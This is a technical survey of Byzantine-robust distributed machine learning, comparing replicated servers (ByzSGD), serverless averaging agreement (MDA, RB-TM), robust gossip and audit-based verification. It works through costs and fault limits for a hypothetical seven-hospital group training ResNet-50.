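They call the experiment a sanity check, which is fair. An aggregation rule can easily exclude a vector that points the wrong way and is 100 times too long, and only one worker in 11 was Byzantine. The two machines also did not try to exploit the differences between server copies.

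A more dangerous attack would combine the two kinds of equivocation described earlier. Byzantine branches would push the server copies apart, while the Byzantine server kept each exchange from bringing them back together. Neither El-Mhamdi and colleagues nor Guerraoui and colleagues describe testing such an attack, although equivocation is the main reason replicated servers are harder to protect than a single trusted one.

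### What the hospital group would have to transmit

If the seven branches and five server copies train ResNet-50, an image network with about 23.5 million parameters, each model or gradient takes up 89.8 MB. Each step of asynchronous ByzSGD takes 35 model transfers and 35 gradient transfers, compared with seven of each for one server.

| Arrangement | Transfers per step | Data per step |
|---|---|---|
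| One server | 14 | 1.26 GB |
| Five copies, synchronous, every first model accepted | 42 | 3.8 GB |
| Five copies, asynchronous | 70 | 6.3 GB |
| Additional traffic when server copies exchange models | 20 | 1.8 GB |

In 1,400 steps, about the length of the longest ByzSGD runs, the asynchronous version would transmit 8.8 TB, compared with 1.8 TB with one server. Exchanges between servers would increase this traffic by about 3 per cent if they took place every ten steps, and by 29 per cent if they took place at every step. The hospital group could therefore choose $T = 10$ with little extra traffic.

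Five times the traffic need not take five times as long, because the server copies work in parallel. If every machine has a connection of one gigabit per second, a single server needs about 5.0 seconds to receive seven gradients, and so does each of the five copies. A branch needs only 3.6 seconds to send its gradient five times, so the servers' connections limit the speed in both cases. This helps explain why ByzSGD's updates took at most 3.2 times as long as ordinary ones, even though the servers multiplied the traffic.

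The result is different if the branches have slower connections than the servers. At 100 megabits per second, a branch needs 7.2 seconds to send one gradient and 36 seconds to send five. Downloading the models takes the same amount of time. Communication for 1,400 steps would then take about 28 hours, compared with 5.6 hours with one server. Grid5000 has fast local connections that would not produce this delay, so the overheads measured there are not a reliable guide to those on the hospital group's network.

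### Larger networks

Guerraoui and colleagues measured speed on networks as large as VGG, which has 129 million parameters (491 MB). They used 18 workers and six servers on CPUs, and ten workers and three servers on GPUs. Garfield's server copies exchange models at every step, as in GuanYu. The table gives the extra time per update compared with ordinary training.

| Arrangement | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
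| Replicated servers that tolerate only crashes | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| One trusted server, Byzantine workers | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Replicated servers, Byzantine workers and servers | 88–544% | 14–292% |

Most of the overhead is present even with one trusted server, so adding protection against Byzantine servers brings less extra overhead if the system already tolerates Byzantine workers. Guerraoui and colleagues put this extra overhead at 53 per cent. On GPUs, full Byzantine resilience added 22 per cent overhead compared with replicated servers that tolerate only crashes.

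Communication caused more than 75 per cent of the overhead, and robust aggregation less than 11 per cent. These tests used aggregation rules other than MDA, but the results fit El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument that MDA's extra computation matters little because most training time is spent waiting for the network. They also suggest that faster aggregation rules would do little to reduce the total overhead. The overhead grew with the size of the network up to a point, then stayed roughly constant.

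On CifarNet, the Byzantine-resilient systems eventually matched the accuracy of ordinary training, but on ResNet-50 they lost up to 10 per cent, with the largest loss in an asynchronous system that had no servers. The crash-tolerant system, which averages the gradients, lost no accuracy, so Guerraoui and colleagues attribute the loss to robust aggregation and, in some systems, to differences between the server copies.

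The speed measurements on large networks included no Byzantine machines, and the researchers tested the combined attack on CifarNet. The hospital group's ResNet-50 is a fairly modest network, but it has 13 times as many parameters as CifarNet, which puts it well beyond the size on which they tested a Byzantine server. They also ran no ByzSGD experiments in which the workers' data differed the way patients differ between hospitals.

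More recent experiments often do not test attacks by the server. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* tests attacks by up to eight of 25 workers on image tasks and two of nine on language tasks, but none by a server. *Bant* (2025), which scores workers with a trial dataset, needs only one honest worker at each step but stores the trial function on a server that it calls "obviously an honest device". Han and colleagues use two servers but assume that both follow the protocol. These experiments can show whether newer aggregation rules resist Byzantine workers, but not how replicated servers perform when one copy is Byzantine.

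## Removing the server

ByzSGD gives the hospital group five server copies in addition to its seven branch machines. The group could do without the extra machines if every branch kept its own copy of the model, computed gradients from its own scans and combined what the other branches sent. Each branch would then be both a worker and a server, so an intruder who captured a branch would control a source of gradients and a copy of the model.

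*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, studies this design without assuming that the branches' data are alike. It also avoids the ByzSGD proof's assumption that messages sometimes happen to arrive in a favorable order.

### What the branches have to achieve

Without a server there is no single model to judge, so the goal has two parts. Suppose $h$ honest branches finish with models whose average is $\bar\theta$. Let $\Delta(\vec\theta)$ be the largest distance between any two of these models, and let $\bar L$ be the average of the honest branches' losses. An algorithm solves $C$-collaborative learning if, for any small $\delta$ that the operator chooses:

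$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\vec\theta)^2 \le \delta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\bar L(\bar\theta)\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)^2\,C^2K^2$$

The left-hand condition means that the honest branches end with nearly the same model. The right-hand condition limits the slope of the average loss at that model to about $CK$, where $K$ is again the heterogeneity, the most that two honest branches' true gradients can differ at one model. $K$ depends on the patients, while $C$ depends on the algorithm, and a smaller $C$ is better.

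Averaging agreement is a simpler problem with no learning in it. Each honest branch starts with a vector $x^{(j)}$ and finishes with a vector $y^{(j)}$. For any whole number $N$ that the operator chooses, the algorithm must ensure:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\vec y)^2 \le \frac{\Delta(\vec x)^2}{4^N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\bar y-\bar x\rVert^2 \le C^2\,\Delta(\vec x)^2$$

Raising $N$ by one halves the maximum distance allowed between honest branches. Suppose the honest values run from 0.8 to 1.2. With $N = 3$ and $C = 0.5$, a deterministic algorithm must bring them within 0.05 of each other and may move their average by at most 0.2.

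### Why the two problems are equivalent

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that an algorithm for either problem yields one for the other with essentially the same $C$. To get from averaging agreement to learning, they use it twice per step, in an algorithm called LEARN:

```
Every branch, at steps t = 1 to T:
    g ← gradient at its own model θ, on a mini-batch of its own data
    γ ← averaging agreement on the gradients, with N = log2(t), rounded up
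    θ ← θ − η γ
    θ ← averaging agreement on the models, with N = 1
All branches return their models from the same randomly chosen step
```

The agreement on gradients has to become more precise over time because the branches' gradients can differ by up to $K$ however long training lasts. At step 1,000, $N$ is 10, so the honest updates differ by at most about a thousandth of the gradients' spread. The agreement on models then halves the distance that has built up between the honest models. Together, the two agreements make this distance shrink roughly as $1/t$, even though the learning rate $\eta$ stays fixed.

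The remaining error is bias, because averaging agreement can move the average gradient by up to $C$ times the gradients' spread. Once the models are close and the sampling noise is small, that spread is about $K$. Each update is therefore within about $CK$ of the true average gradient, and training makes progress as long as the norm of that gradient is larger than this error.

The proof assumes that losses are never negative, that gradients change smoothly, that sampling noise has bounded variance, and that the operator knows an upper limit on the initial loss. To decide when to stop, the operator also needs upper estimates of several other constants, including $K$, which a hospital group would find hard to estimate without comparing its branches' data. Higher precision, meaning a smaller $\delta$, also requires much more computation. The number of steps grows as $1/\delta^3$ and the mini-batch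 size as $1/\delta^2$, so halving $\delta$ takes about 32 times as many gradient computations.

Conversely, a learning algorithm can be used to average vectors. Each branch $j$ holds a vector $x^{(j)}$ and uses the loss $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-x^{(j)}\rVert^2$, whose gradient is $\theta-x^{(j)}$. At any model $\theta$, two branches' gradients differ by the distance between their vectors, so $K=\Delta(\vec x)$. The average gradient at $\bar\theta$ is $\bar\theta-\bar x$. If the learning algorithm keeps the norm of that gradient within $CK$, then $\bar\theta$ is within $C\,\Delta(\vec x)$ of the honest average $\bar x$, so the algorithm has solved averaging agreement.

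If no algorithm can average with $C$ below some limit, no algorithm can learn with $C$ below it either, because such a learning algorithm could also solve the averaging problem. The limit applies to guarantees that cover every permitted loss, so a method may still do better on a particular neural network.

### How good any guarantee can be

The limit on $C$ rests on the case where all honest branches start with the same value. Their spread is then zero, so they must all finish with that value. Suppose one branch has gathered $q$ values and $q-f$ of them are the same. The other $f$ may all be Byzantine, so every honest branch may have started with the common value, and the branch has to output it.

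In an example with seven branches, one is Byzantine, four honest branches hold 0, and two hold 1. The Byzantine branch also sends 0, and the network delays the messages from one of the branches holding 1. Each branch holding 0 gathers five 0s and one 1, and must output 0. The other honest branches must finish close to them, so all the honest branches end near 0. But the average of the honest values is 1/3 and their spread is 1, so $C$ is at least 1/3.

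With the losses from the previous argument, this is a learning problem with $K=1$ in which all the models end at 0. The average gradient there is −1/3, so with one Byzantine branch out of seven, no asynchronous method can guarantee a gradient shorter than about $K/3$. The general limit is $2f/h$ when each branch waits for as many messages as there are honest branches.

Two Byzantine branches raise the limit to 0.8. One honest branch holds 0, the other four honest branches hold 1, and both Byzantine branches send 0. If the messages from two of the branches holding 1 are slow, the honest branch holding 0 gathers three 0s and two 1s. It must output 0, and the other four must agree with it, although the honest average is 0.8.

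El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that these limits also hold with a trusted server, so removing the server does not cause them. The limits arise because a Byzantine branch can pass for an honest one with unusual patients. A synchronous network helps because every honest message arrives, but the limit is still $f/h$, or 1/6 with one Byzantine branch and 2/5 with two. The problem goes away only when the branches have similar data. If all branches draw from the same distribution, a shorter version of LEARN can bring the gradient below any chosen $\delta$. This version skips the agreement on gradients, so each branch updates its model with its own gradient, and the branches then agree on models.

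### Averaging with MDA

Their simpler algorithm for averaging agreement applies MDA repeatedly. In each round, every branch sends its vector to the others, waits until it has $n-f$ vectors including its own, applies MDA and starts the next round with the result. With seven branches, one of them Byzantine, each branch gathers six vectors and averages the five closest together.

This needs $n\ge 6f+1$, twice as many machines per fault as the usual limit. To see why, compare the averages at two honest branches, each taken over $n-2f$ vectors. Up to $2f$ of the honest vectors may differ between them, each by at most the honest spread $\Delta$. Each average may also include $f$ Byzantine vectors. MDA keeps these within $\Delta$ of some honest vector that both branches selected, so a Byzantine vector at one branch can be at most $2\Delta$ from one at the other. The two averages therefore differ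 by at most

$$\frac{2f\cdot\Delta+f\cdot2\Delta}{n-2f}=\frac{4f}{n-2f}\,\Delta$$

This is less than $\Delta$ only if $n>6f$. Seven branches, one of them faulty, just meet this condition, and each round reduces the spread to at most 80 per cent of its previous value.

With six branches the attack succeeds. Suppose the honest branches hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The Byzantine branch sends −1.99 to the two branches at −1 and delays the message to them from one of the branches at 1. The two branches at −1 then each gather −1.99, −1, −1, 0 and 1. MDA drops the 1, since the other four values span only 1.99, and returns −0.9975. The mirror image of this attack leaves the other pair at 0.9975, so the gap between the pairs shrinks only from 2 to 1.995. The Byzantine branch can make this reduction arbitrarily small.

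### Averaging with reliable broadcast

The other algorithm, RB-TM, needs only $n\ge3f+1$, so seven branches can tolerate two Byzantine members. No algorithm can do better, because the split that defeats exact agreement among six machines also defeats averaging agreement. RB-TM reaches this bound by preventing equivocation, which MDA allows.

Reliable broadcast sends a message so that no two honest machines accept different versions of it. In Bracha's protocol, the sender gives its vector to every branch, and each branch repeats the version it received to all the others. With seven branches and two faults, a branch announces that it is ready to accept a version once five branches have repeated it or three others have announced that they are ready to accept it. It accepts the version after five such announcements. Any two groups of five branches share at least one honest branch, so a Byzantine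 sender can get at most one value accepted and can no longer have A accept 0.7 while B accepts 1.3.

Two honest branches might still collect vectors from different senders. RB-TM limits this with a witness mechanism that Abraham, Amit and Dolev published in 2004. Each branch tells the others which five vectors it accepted first, then waits until it has every vector on the lists of five branches. Any two honest branches will have used at least one list from the same honest branch, so they share at least five vectors.

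Each branch then takes a trimmed mean, dropping the two highest and two lowest values of every parameter. At most two values are false, so every remaining value lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The values that two honest branches keep differ in at most $f$ places, so each round shrinks the gap between honest branches in any parameter to at most $f/(n-2f)$ of its previous size, which is two thirds when $n = 7$ and $f = 2$.

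The formulas of El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the following results for seven branches. The round counts are for agreeing on gradients at step 1,000.

| Algorithm | Byzantine branches | Gap left after one round, at most | Rounds | Guaranteed $C$ | Lowest $C$ any asynchronous method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 1 | 80% | 35 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| RB-TM | 1 | 20% | 11 | 1.63 | 0.33 |
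| RB-TM | 2 | 67% | 26 | 3.58 | 0.80 |

MDA is meant to be more accurate than RB-TM. In a large group with few faults, its $C$ approaches $3f/h$, only one and a half times the lower limit, while RB-TM guarantees $4f/\sqrt h$. MDA needs at least seven branches, and with exactly seven its guarantee is weaker than RB-TM's. With eight, its guarantee is already stronger, with a $C$ of 1.36 against 1.51 for RB-TM.

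For a small group, these guarantees are weaker than what an honest branch can get by training alone. Suppose an honest branch ignores the others and trains until its own gradient is zero. At that model, every other honest branch's gradient has length at most $K$, so the average honest gradient has length at most $K(h-1)/h$. This bound is $0.83K$ with one Byzantine branch and $0.8K$ with two, which is better than any guarantee in the table. The bound for two Byzantine branches equals the lower limit for every asynchronous method.

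Training alone does not solve collaborative learning, because each branch would end with a different model. $K$ also leaves out the errors from having too few scans, which are a large part of the reason to collaborate. Still, the theory does not guarantee that working together helps a group of seven branches handle differences between their patients. MDA's guarantee becomes better than that of training alone at ten branches with one fault, where the figures are 0.69 for MDA and 0.89 for training alone.

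If the branches' patients differ greatly, a single shared model may be the wrong goal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that their definition also covers personalised learning, in which each branch trains its own model, with a penalty for moving away from a common one. The branches then need to agree only on the common model. A children's hospital could keep a model suited to children and still learn from the rest of the group.

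### What it costs to run

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured updates per second on Grid5000 with ten machines. Each algorithm allowed for one Byzantine machine, and the baseline was peer-to-peer training that averages everything.

| Algorithm | Slowdown with similar data | Slowdown with differing data |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | at most 1.7 times | "almost the triple" |
| RB-TM | slightly more than 10 times | twice the slowdown with similar data |

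"Almost the triple" could mean either a slowdown factor of nearly 3 or nearly three times 1.7, about 5. The slowdown was larger for small networks. Ordinary training of a small network leaves most of the connection's capacity unused, while the robust algorithms' many extra rounds fill it. RB-TM is slower than MDA because reliable broadcast and the witness mechanism need many more messages.

In a separate run with seven machines, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 progressed much as the baseline did under both algorithms, and the versions for similar data did better than those for differing data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the evaluation "by no means exhaustive" and report no attack in any of these experiments, so the results measure the overhead of the protection but don't show whether it works.

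For a group of seven, the number of rounds the proof requires would be a serious burden. One round of MDA takes 42 transfers, or 3.8 GB for ResNet-50. At step 1,000, agreement on gradients takes 35 rounds and agreement on models takes four, for a total of about 147 GB. Asynchronous ByzSGD transmits 6.3 GB. If the branches' data were alike, four rounds would be enough, and they would transmit about 15 GB.

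A larger group needs fewer rounds. With ten machines and similar data, the formula gives two rounds, compared with one for plain averaging, which fits the measured slowdown of 1.7. With differing data, it gives 16 rounds at step 1,000. The measured slowdown is well below that, so the implementation may have used fewer rounds than the proof requires, or the measurements may come mostly from early steps.

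### Why older forms of agreement do not fit

Averaging agreement is a relaxed version of approximate agreement, which researchers have studied since the 1980s. In *Round and Resilience-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees and Block Graphs*, Fuchs, Ghinea and colleagues (2025) review their own and others' results. For agreement on single numbers, the first asynchronous protocol needed more than five machines per fault, and later ones need more than three. Synchronous protocols with digital signatures need only an honest majority. Convergence speed is also limited. With seven machines, two of them Byzantine, no deterministic protocol can guarantee to shrink the gap between honest machines' values to less than two ninths of its original size in one synchronous round.

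Models are long vectors, and approximate agreement on vectors requires every result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Suppose a branch receives three vectors at the corners of a triangle, one of which may be false. Any side could connect the two honest vectors, and no point lies on all three sides, so the branch has no safe choice. A fourth vector in the same plane makes a safe choice possible, but every further parameter requires more machines.

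In an asynchronous network, the number of machines must exceed $(d+2)f$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters and $f$ is the number of Byzantine machines. Two parameters and one Byzantine machine require at least five machines in total, and ResNet-50 requires more than 23.5 million for each Byzantine one. Each machine also has to intersect the convex hulls of many subsets of vectors in every round, which takes a lot of computation.

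Averaging agreement avoids this by dropping the requirement that the output lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, so the number of machines needed no longer depends on the size of the model. RB-TM keeps each parameter within the range of its honest values, but the resulting vector may lie outside that hull. Fuchs and colleagues avoid intersecting convex hulls by reducing the problem to single numbers, but only for inputs that are points on trees and similar graphs.

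### Agreeing on a geometric median

Averaging agreement aims for the mean, which is sensitive to extreme values. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. In this approach, the branches exchange messages in synchronised rounds and use reliable broadcast.

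No branch knows which vectors are honest, so each one computes the geometric median of every subset of $n-f$ vectors. The smallest ball containing these medians shows how uncertain the right answer is, and Cambus and colleagues measure an algorithm's error as a multiple of the ball's radius. Krum and the convex hull approach have no finite bound by this measure. This is less serious than it sounds, because in both proofs the ball shrinks to a point, so even a small error counts as infinite.

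Their result for MDA is that the branches may never converge if each one selects the subset of smallest diameter and takes its geometric median. Suppose half of the honest branches hold one vector and half hold another. The Byzantine branches send a few extra copies of each vector to the branches that already hold it. Each honest branch can then select a subset in which its own vector is in the majority. The geometric median of that subset is the branch's own vector, so the next round begins with the same vectors.

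Cambus and colleagues therefore propose a hyperbox algorithm. For each parameter, a branch drops enough of the highest and lowest values to leave an interval within the honest range. These intervals form a box. The branch also finds the smallest box that contains all its geometric medians, then moves to the middle of the overlap between the two boxes. For any $f<n/3$, the longest side of the box around the honest vectors shrinks by at least half in every round. The error is at most $2\sqrt d$ times the radius of the ball. For ResNet-50 this factor is about 9,700, so the guarantee is weak for large models.

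The experiments tested the algorithms on handwritten digits with ten branches. The Byzantine branches reversed the sign of their gradients. The branches' data differed only mildly, since each branch held between 5 and 15 per cent of every class.

| Aggregation, without a server | One Byzantine branch | Two Byzantine branches |
|---|---|---|
| MDA (mean) | did not converge | did not converge |
| Hyperbox (mean) | did not converge | did not converge |
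| Smallest-diameter subset (geometric median) | 77.8% | 65%, unstable |
| Hyperbox (geometric median) | 78.8% | 62% |

With one Byzantine branch and a trusted server, all four methods exceeded 91 per cent accuracy on the same task, so removing the server lowered accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. When each branch held at most two of the ten digits, both kinds of aggregation failed without a server. The smallest-diameter version of the geometric median converged with one Byzantine branch, although in theory it might not have. It probably converged because the attack, a simple reversal of signs, does not exploit the weakness in the proof.

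The failure of MDA may not contradict the theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, which covers ten branches with one fault, because the training procedure that Cambus and colleagues describe differs from LEARN. Its branches agree on gradients and then update their models, but they do not agree on the models themselves. After 100 steps, some branches' models were learning well and others were not, as one would expect if nothing brought the models closer together again. Cambus and colleagues instead attribute the failure to branches agreeing on gradients that did not suit them. Running the full LEARN algorithm under the same attack could show which explanation is right.

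### When a branch hears only its neighbours

So far every branch has exchanged vectors with every other. In a larger organisation, a branch might communicate only with a few neighbours. The usual method is then gossip, in which branch $i$ repeatedly moves its model $x_i$ towards those of its neighbours:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i-\eta\sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much branch $j$ contributes to branch $i$'s result. Because that result is a weighted sum, one Byzantine neighbour can move it anywhere, and the honest branches then pass the error on to their neighbours.

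UBAR, called MOZI in an early version, defends against this with two tests. A branch keeps the neighbours' models that are closest to its own, then checks how well they perform on its own data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that an attacker could craft a model that does well on one branch's data but badly elsewhere. The second test also works poorly when patients differ between branches. For example, a children's hospital would reject good models from its neighbours because they do badly on children's scans. UBAR's analysis also assumes that the loss is convex, which is not true of neural networks, and that honest branches' models eventually stop drifting apart.

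Clipped gossip, proposed by He and colleagues, limits how far any neighbour can move a branch's model. If the difference between the two models is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the branch shortens it to $\tau$ before including it in the sum. With $\tau=0.2$ and a weight of one third, a neighbour that sends −41 can move the model by no more than 0.067 in a step. The guarantee covers neural networks and branches with differing data. But *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), lists the tolerable share of Byzantine machines as 1 in 10,240 in its table of methods. This limit comes from the proof, and the method may withstand far more in practice, but the proof gives a hospital group no assurance.

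Farhadkhani and colleagues return to a network where every branch can reach every other, and propose MoNNA. Each branch updates its model with the momentum of its gradients and sends the updated model to the others. It then waits for $n-f-1$ models, discards the $f$ farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own. This takes far less computation than MDA. A branch never discards its own model, however unusual its patients are, but other branches may still discard it.

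MoNNA needs at least 11 machines per Byzantine one. It can manage with slightly more than five if the branches compute about $f$ times as many gradients, so the hospital group could tolerate one Byzantine branch. The squared length of the gradient falls to the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2$$

where $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared distance between an honest branch's gradient and the honest average. No method can do better than this order of magnitude. In asynchronous experiments on two image tasks, with a fifth of the machines faulty and four kinds of attack, MoNNA almost matched the accuracy of ordinary training.

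| Method | Network | Branches' data | Requirement | Byzantine branches tolerated out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN with RB-TM | all linked, asynchronous | may differ | $n\ge3f+1$ | 2 |
| LEARN with MDA | all linked, asynchronous | may differ | $n\ge6f+1$ | 1 |
| MoNNA | all linked, asynchronous | may differ | $n\ge11f$, or $n>5f$ with more computation | 0, or 1 |
| Clipped gossip | neighbours only, synchronous | may differ | $n\ge10{,}240f$ | 0 |

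### Fault limits on sparse networks

In a sparse network, the positions of Byzantine machines matter as well as their number. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) replace the count with two quantities. The first, $b$, is the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest machine. The second, $\mu$, is the algebraic connectivity of the network formed by the honest machines and the links among them. It is zero if the honest machines fall into separate groups and grows as they become harder to separate.

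Their method applies a robust rule to the differences between a branch's model and its neighbours' models. Clipped gossip and MoNNA's averaging rule are both special cases. If a constant $\rho$ describes how far the rule can err, one synchronous exchange is sure to bring the honest models closer, on average, to where their average started, provided that

$$2\rho b<\mu$$

Gaucher and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee this once the Byzantine weight is too large for the network's connectivity. When all branches are linked with equal weight, $b=f$ and $\mu=n-f$, so $\rho=1$ gives the familiar limit of one third on the faulty share. Their practical rule, CS₊, has $\rho=2$, so in the same setting it needs more than five machines per fault. They criticise clipped gossip because its original threshold depends on information that an honest branch does not have.

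Applied to seven branches with one Byzantine member and links of weight 1, the condition shows how many links the group needs.

| Links per branch | $\mu$ among the six honest branches | Condition with $\rho=1$ ($\mu>2$) | Condition for CS₊ ($\mu>4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in a ring | 0.27 | fails | fails |
| 4, two on each side | 2.27 | holds | fails |
| 6, all linked | 6 | holds | holds |

The ring fails because a branch next to the Byzantine one has two neighbours, one honest and one not, and so has no majority to rely on. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) likewise lists the need for a highly connected network as a limitation of robust methods for sparse networks.

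Even when the condition holds, more exchanges are not always better. With all seven branches linked and one Byzantine, a single exchange with CS₊ reduces the average squared error to at most two thirds of its previous value. Repeated exchanges bring the honest models closer together, but each one lets the Byzantine branch shift their average a little. The bound on the total shift is 24 times the models' original variance, so the honest branches could in theory agree on a model much worse than the ones they started with.

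The position of a Byzantine branch makes no difference when a server combines all updates with equal weights. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) explains that a harmful update that gets past the server's filter reaches every branch in one round, whichever branch sent it. In a sparse network, position can matter a great deal. If six branches communicated only through a seventh, the group would again depend on one branch as its server, and an intruder there would cut all the honest branches off from each other.

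Some newer results allow more faults by assuming more about the data. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) tolerates any share of Byzantine machines below one half, and honest machines do not need to know how many are Byzantine. But like the ByzSGD proof, it assumes all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution.

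## Checking the server's work

ByzSGD and the serverless methods outvote a bad machine. The other approach is to let one machine aggregate, then check its result.

Such a check can verify either that the server correctly combined the gradients it received or that those gradients were honest. Suppose five honest branches send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the two Byzantine branches both send −41, and the group uses plain averaging. The correct average is −11, so a server that returns −11 passes any check of its arithmetic, but the model still takes a large step in the wrong direction.

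If the server had to prove that it ran MDA, the result would be 1.0. The branches would then have the same protection and weaknesses as with a trusted server running MDA. Checking the second claim directly is harder, because an honest gradient depends on data that only one branch holds.

### Auditing random machines

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, check both claims. Their protocol is for groups that pool their computers to train a large model on public data. It has no separate server. Each machine computes gradients and also does an equal share of the aggregation, so with seven machines each one combines a seventh of the parameters. Fewer than half of the machines may be Byzantine. One step goes as follows:

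1. A public random seed determines each machine's mini-batch, and the machine computes its gradient on that batch.
2. Each machine splits its gradient into as many parts as there are machines and broadcasts a hash of every part. The hash is a commitment, because the machine cannot later claim to have computed a different gradient. It then sends one part to each machine.
3. Each machine combines the versions of its part with a robust rule, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
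4. The machines jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or influence. They use it to check the aggregation and to choose validators.
5. Each validator recomputes another machine's gradient and compares it with the hashes, instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.
6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the machines repeat the calculation. They ban the accused machine if the report is right and the validator if it is wrong.

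The robust rule is CenteredClip, which finds the point $x$ where

$$\sum_i (g_i - x)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - x\rVert}\right) = 0$$

Each gradient pulls $x$ towards itself in proportion to its distance, up to a maximum of $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, the seven gradients above give 0.6, compared with −11 for the plain average.

A Byzantine machine could return a false $x$ for its part, and no other machine has all the versions needed to repeat the calculation. But every machine can work out its own term in the sum. It then takes the inner product of that term with a random vector and broadcasts the result. If $x$ is correct, the results from all the machines add up to zero. Since the aggregating machine committed to $x$ before anyone knew the random vector, a false $x$ almost certainly gives a different total. Other Byzantine machines could misreport their results to hide the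 error, but they risk a ban whenever an honest validator audits them.

Results can't be checked by recomputing them if a machine refuses to send its data. In such cases, any machine can have another removed, but it is then removed too. Abusing this rule doesn't help Byzantine machines. If two of seven machines are Byzantine and one of them has an honest machine removed, only one of the remaining five is Byzantine.

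The checks add little traffic because they consist of hashes and single numbers. Seven machines training ResNet-50 would transmit about 1.1 GB in total per step, compared with 1.26 GB for one ordinary server and 6.3 GB for asynchronous ByzSGD.

#### What the audits achieved

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 machines. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until they were banned. The attacks included sending reversed gradients scaled up 1,000 times, gradients 1,000 steps out of date, and gradients computed from wrong labels, as well as the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

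With one validator per step and $\tau = 1$, training recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. The machines usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. This is plausible because uniform random draws with one validator would take about 37 steps on average. For two attackers among seven machines, the same calculation gives about ten steps.

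Without an attack, the protection hardly affected accuracy. Ordinary training reached 93.5 per cent, and after 25,000 steps accuracy with the protection was 0.6 per cent lower for $\tau = 1$ and 0.1 per cent higher for $\tau = 10$. Most of the rules that Gorbunov and colleagues ran on a trusted server for comparison failed against most attacks. The coordinate-wise median of the gradients did not converge even without an attack. ByzSGD takes the median only of models, so this result does not apply to it directly.

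They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers and one validator. The loss rose sharply under some attacks but recovered much faster than it would have in training from scratch. They did not test "A Little Is Enough", the attack that had required a second validator, in these runs. The attackers in all the main experiments falsified gradients, so the evidence that the protocol catches a false aggregate comes from the analysis.

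### Why a hospital cannot open its gradients to audit

A validator can recompute a gradient only if it has the same mini-batch. With public data, this takes only computing time. In the hospital group, the audited branch would have to send its patients' scans to another branch, and to all the branches if the validator reported a mismatch. With one audit per step, each branch would be audited about 200 times in 1,400 steps and, at 128 scans per mini-batch, would hand over up to 25,600 scans. A Byzantine validator could also make a false accusation to have a batch of scans sent to every branch, and its only penalty would be removal from the group.

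An audit would also prove less than it does with public data, because a Byzantine branch could invent scans or change their labels and still submit a gradient that matches them. If the validator used its own scans instead, an honest branch with different patients would fail the audit.

Gorbunov and colleagues justify assuming shared data by citing a proof that no method can reach arbitrary accuracy without it. This result agrees with the limits on $C$ in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*.

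The hospital group could still use the part of the protocol that checks aggregation. A validator would ask a branch for the gradient it had committed to, compare it with the hashes, and recompute the numbers the branch had broadcast. The validator would not need the scans, although the gradient can reveal something about them. But without the scans, CenteredClip would be the only protection against false gradients.

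### Checking a sum with a random vector

*EIFL* uses a similar inner product to check a single server. It is a method for federated learning, in which each worker usually trains the model on its own data for a while and then sends the updated model in place of a gradient. Each worker adds random masks that hide its model and later cancel out. The server adds up the masked models and returns the sum. The workers then check it:

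1. Each worker hashes the sum and uses the hash as the seed of a random number generator, which produces a vector $V$ as long as the model.
2. It computes the inner product of $V$ with its own model, masks this number, signs it and sends it to the others through the server.
3. The workers exchange the information needed to remove the masks and calculate the summed model $g$. They accept it only if

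$$V\cdot g = \sum_i V\cdot g_i$$

Suppose three workers hold (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the true sum is (3, 3), but the server returns a sum that unmasks to (3, 4). If the resulting $V$ is (4, 7), the workers' inner products are 18, 8 and 7, which add up to 33, but the inner product with the false sum is 40. The server would pass the check only if $V$ were perpendicular to its error. It cannot choose a suitable $V$, because any change to the false sum changes the hash and therefore $V$. Sending different sums to different workers should also fail, since their inner products would come from different vectors.

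The check does not catch every omission. The protocol lets workers drop out as long as a set minimum remains. If the hospital group set the minimum at five, the server could falsely report that two honest branches had disconnected, and the check would still pass because the sum of the other five would be correct.

EIFL does not tolerate Byzantine workers, and its threat model explicitly excludes them. The server computes a plain sum, so one bad model can ruin the result without affecting the check. A Byzantine worker could also send a wrong inner product and make an honest server's result fail the check. Since the masks hide the individual numbers, the other workers could not tell who was responsible. The method also cannot simply switch to a robust rule, because the equation above holds for sums but not for medians or MDA.

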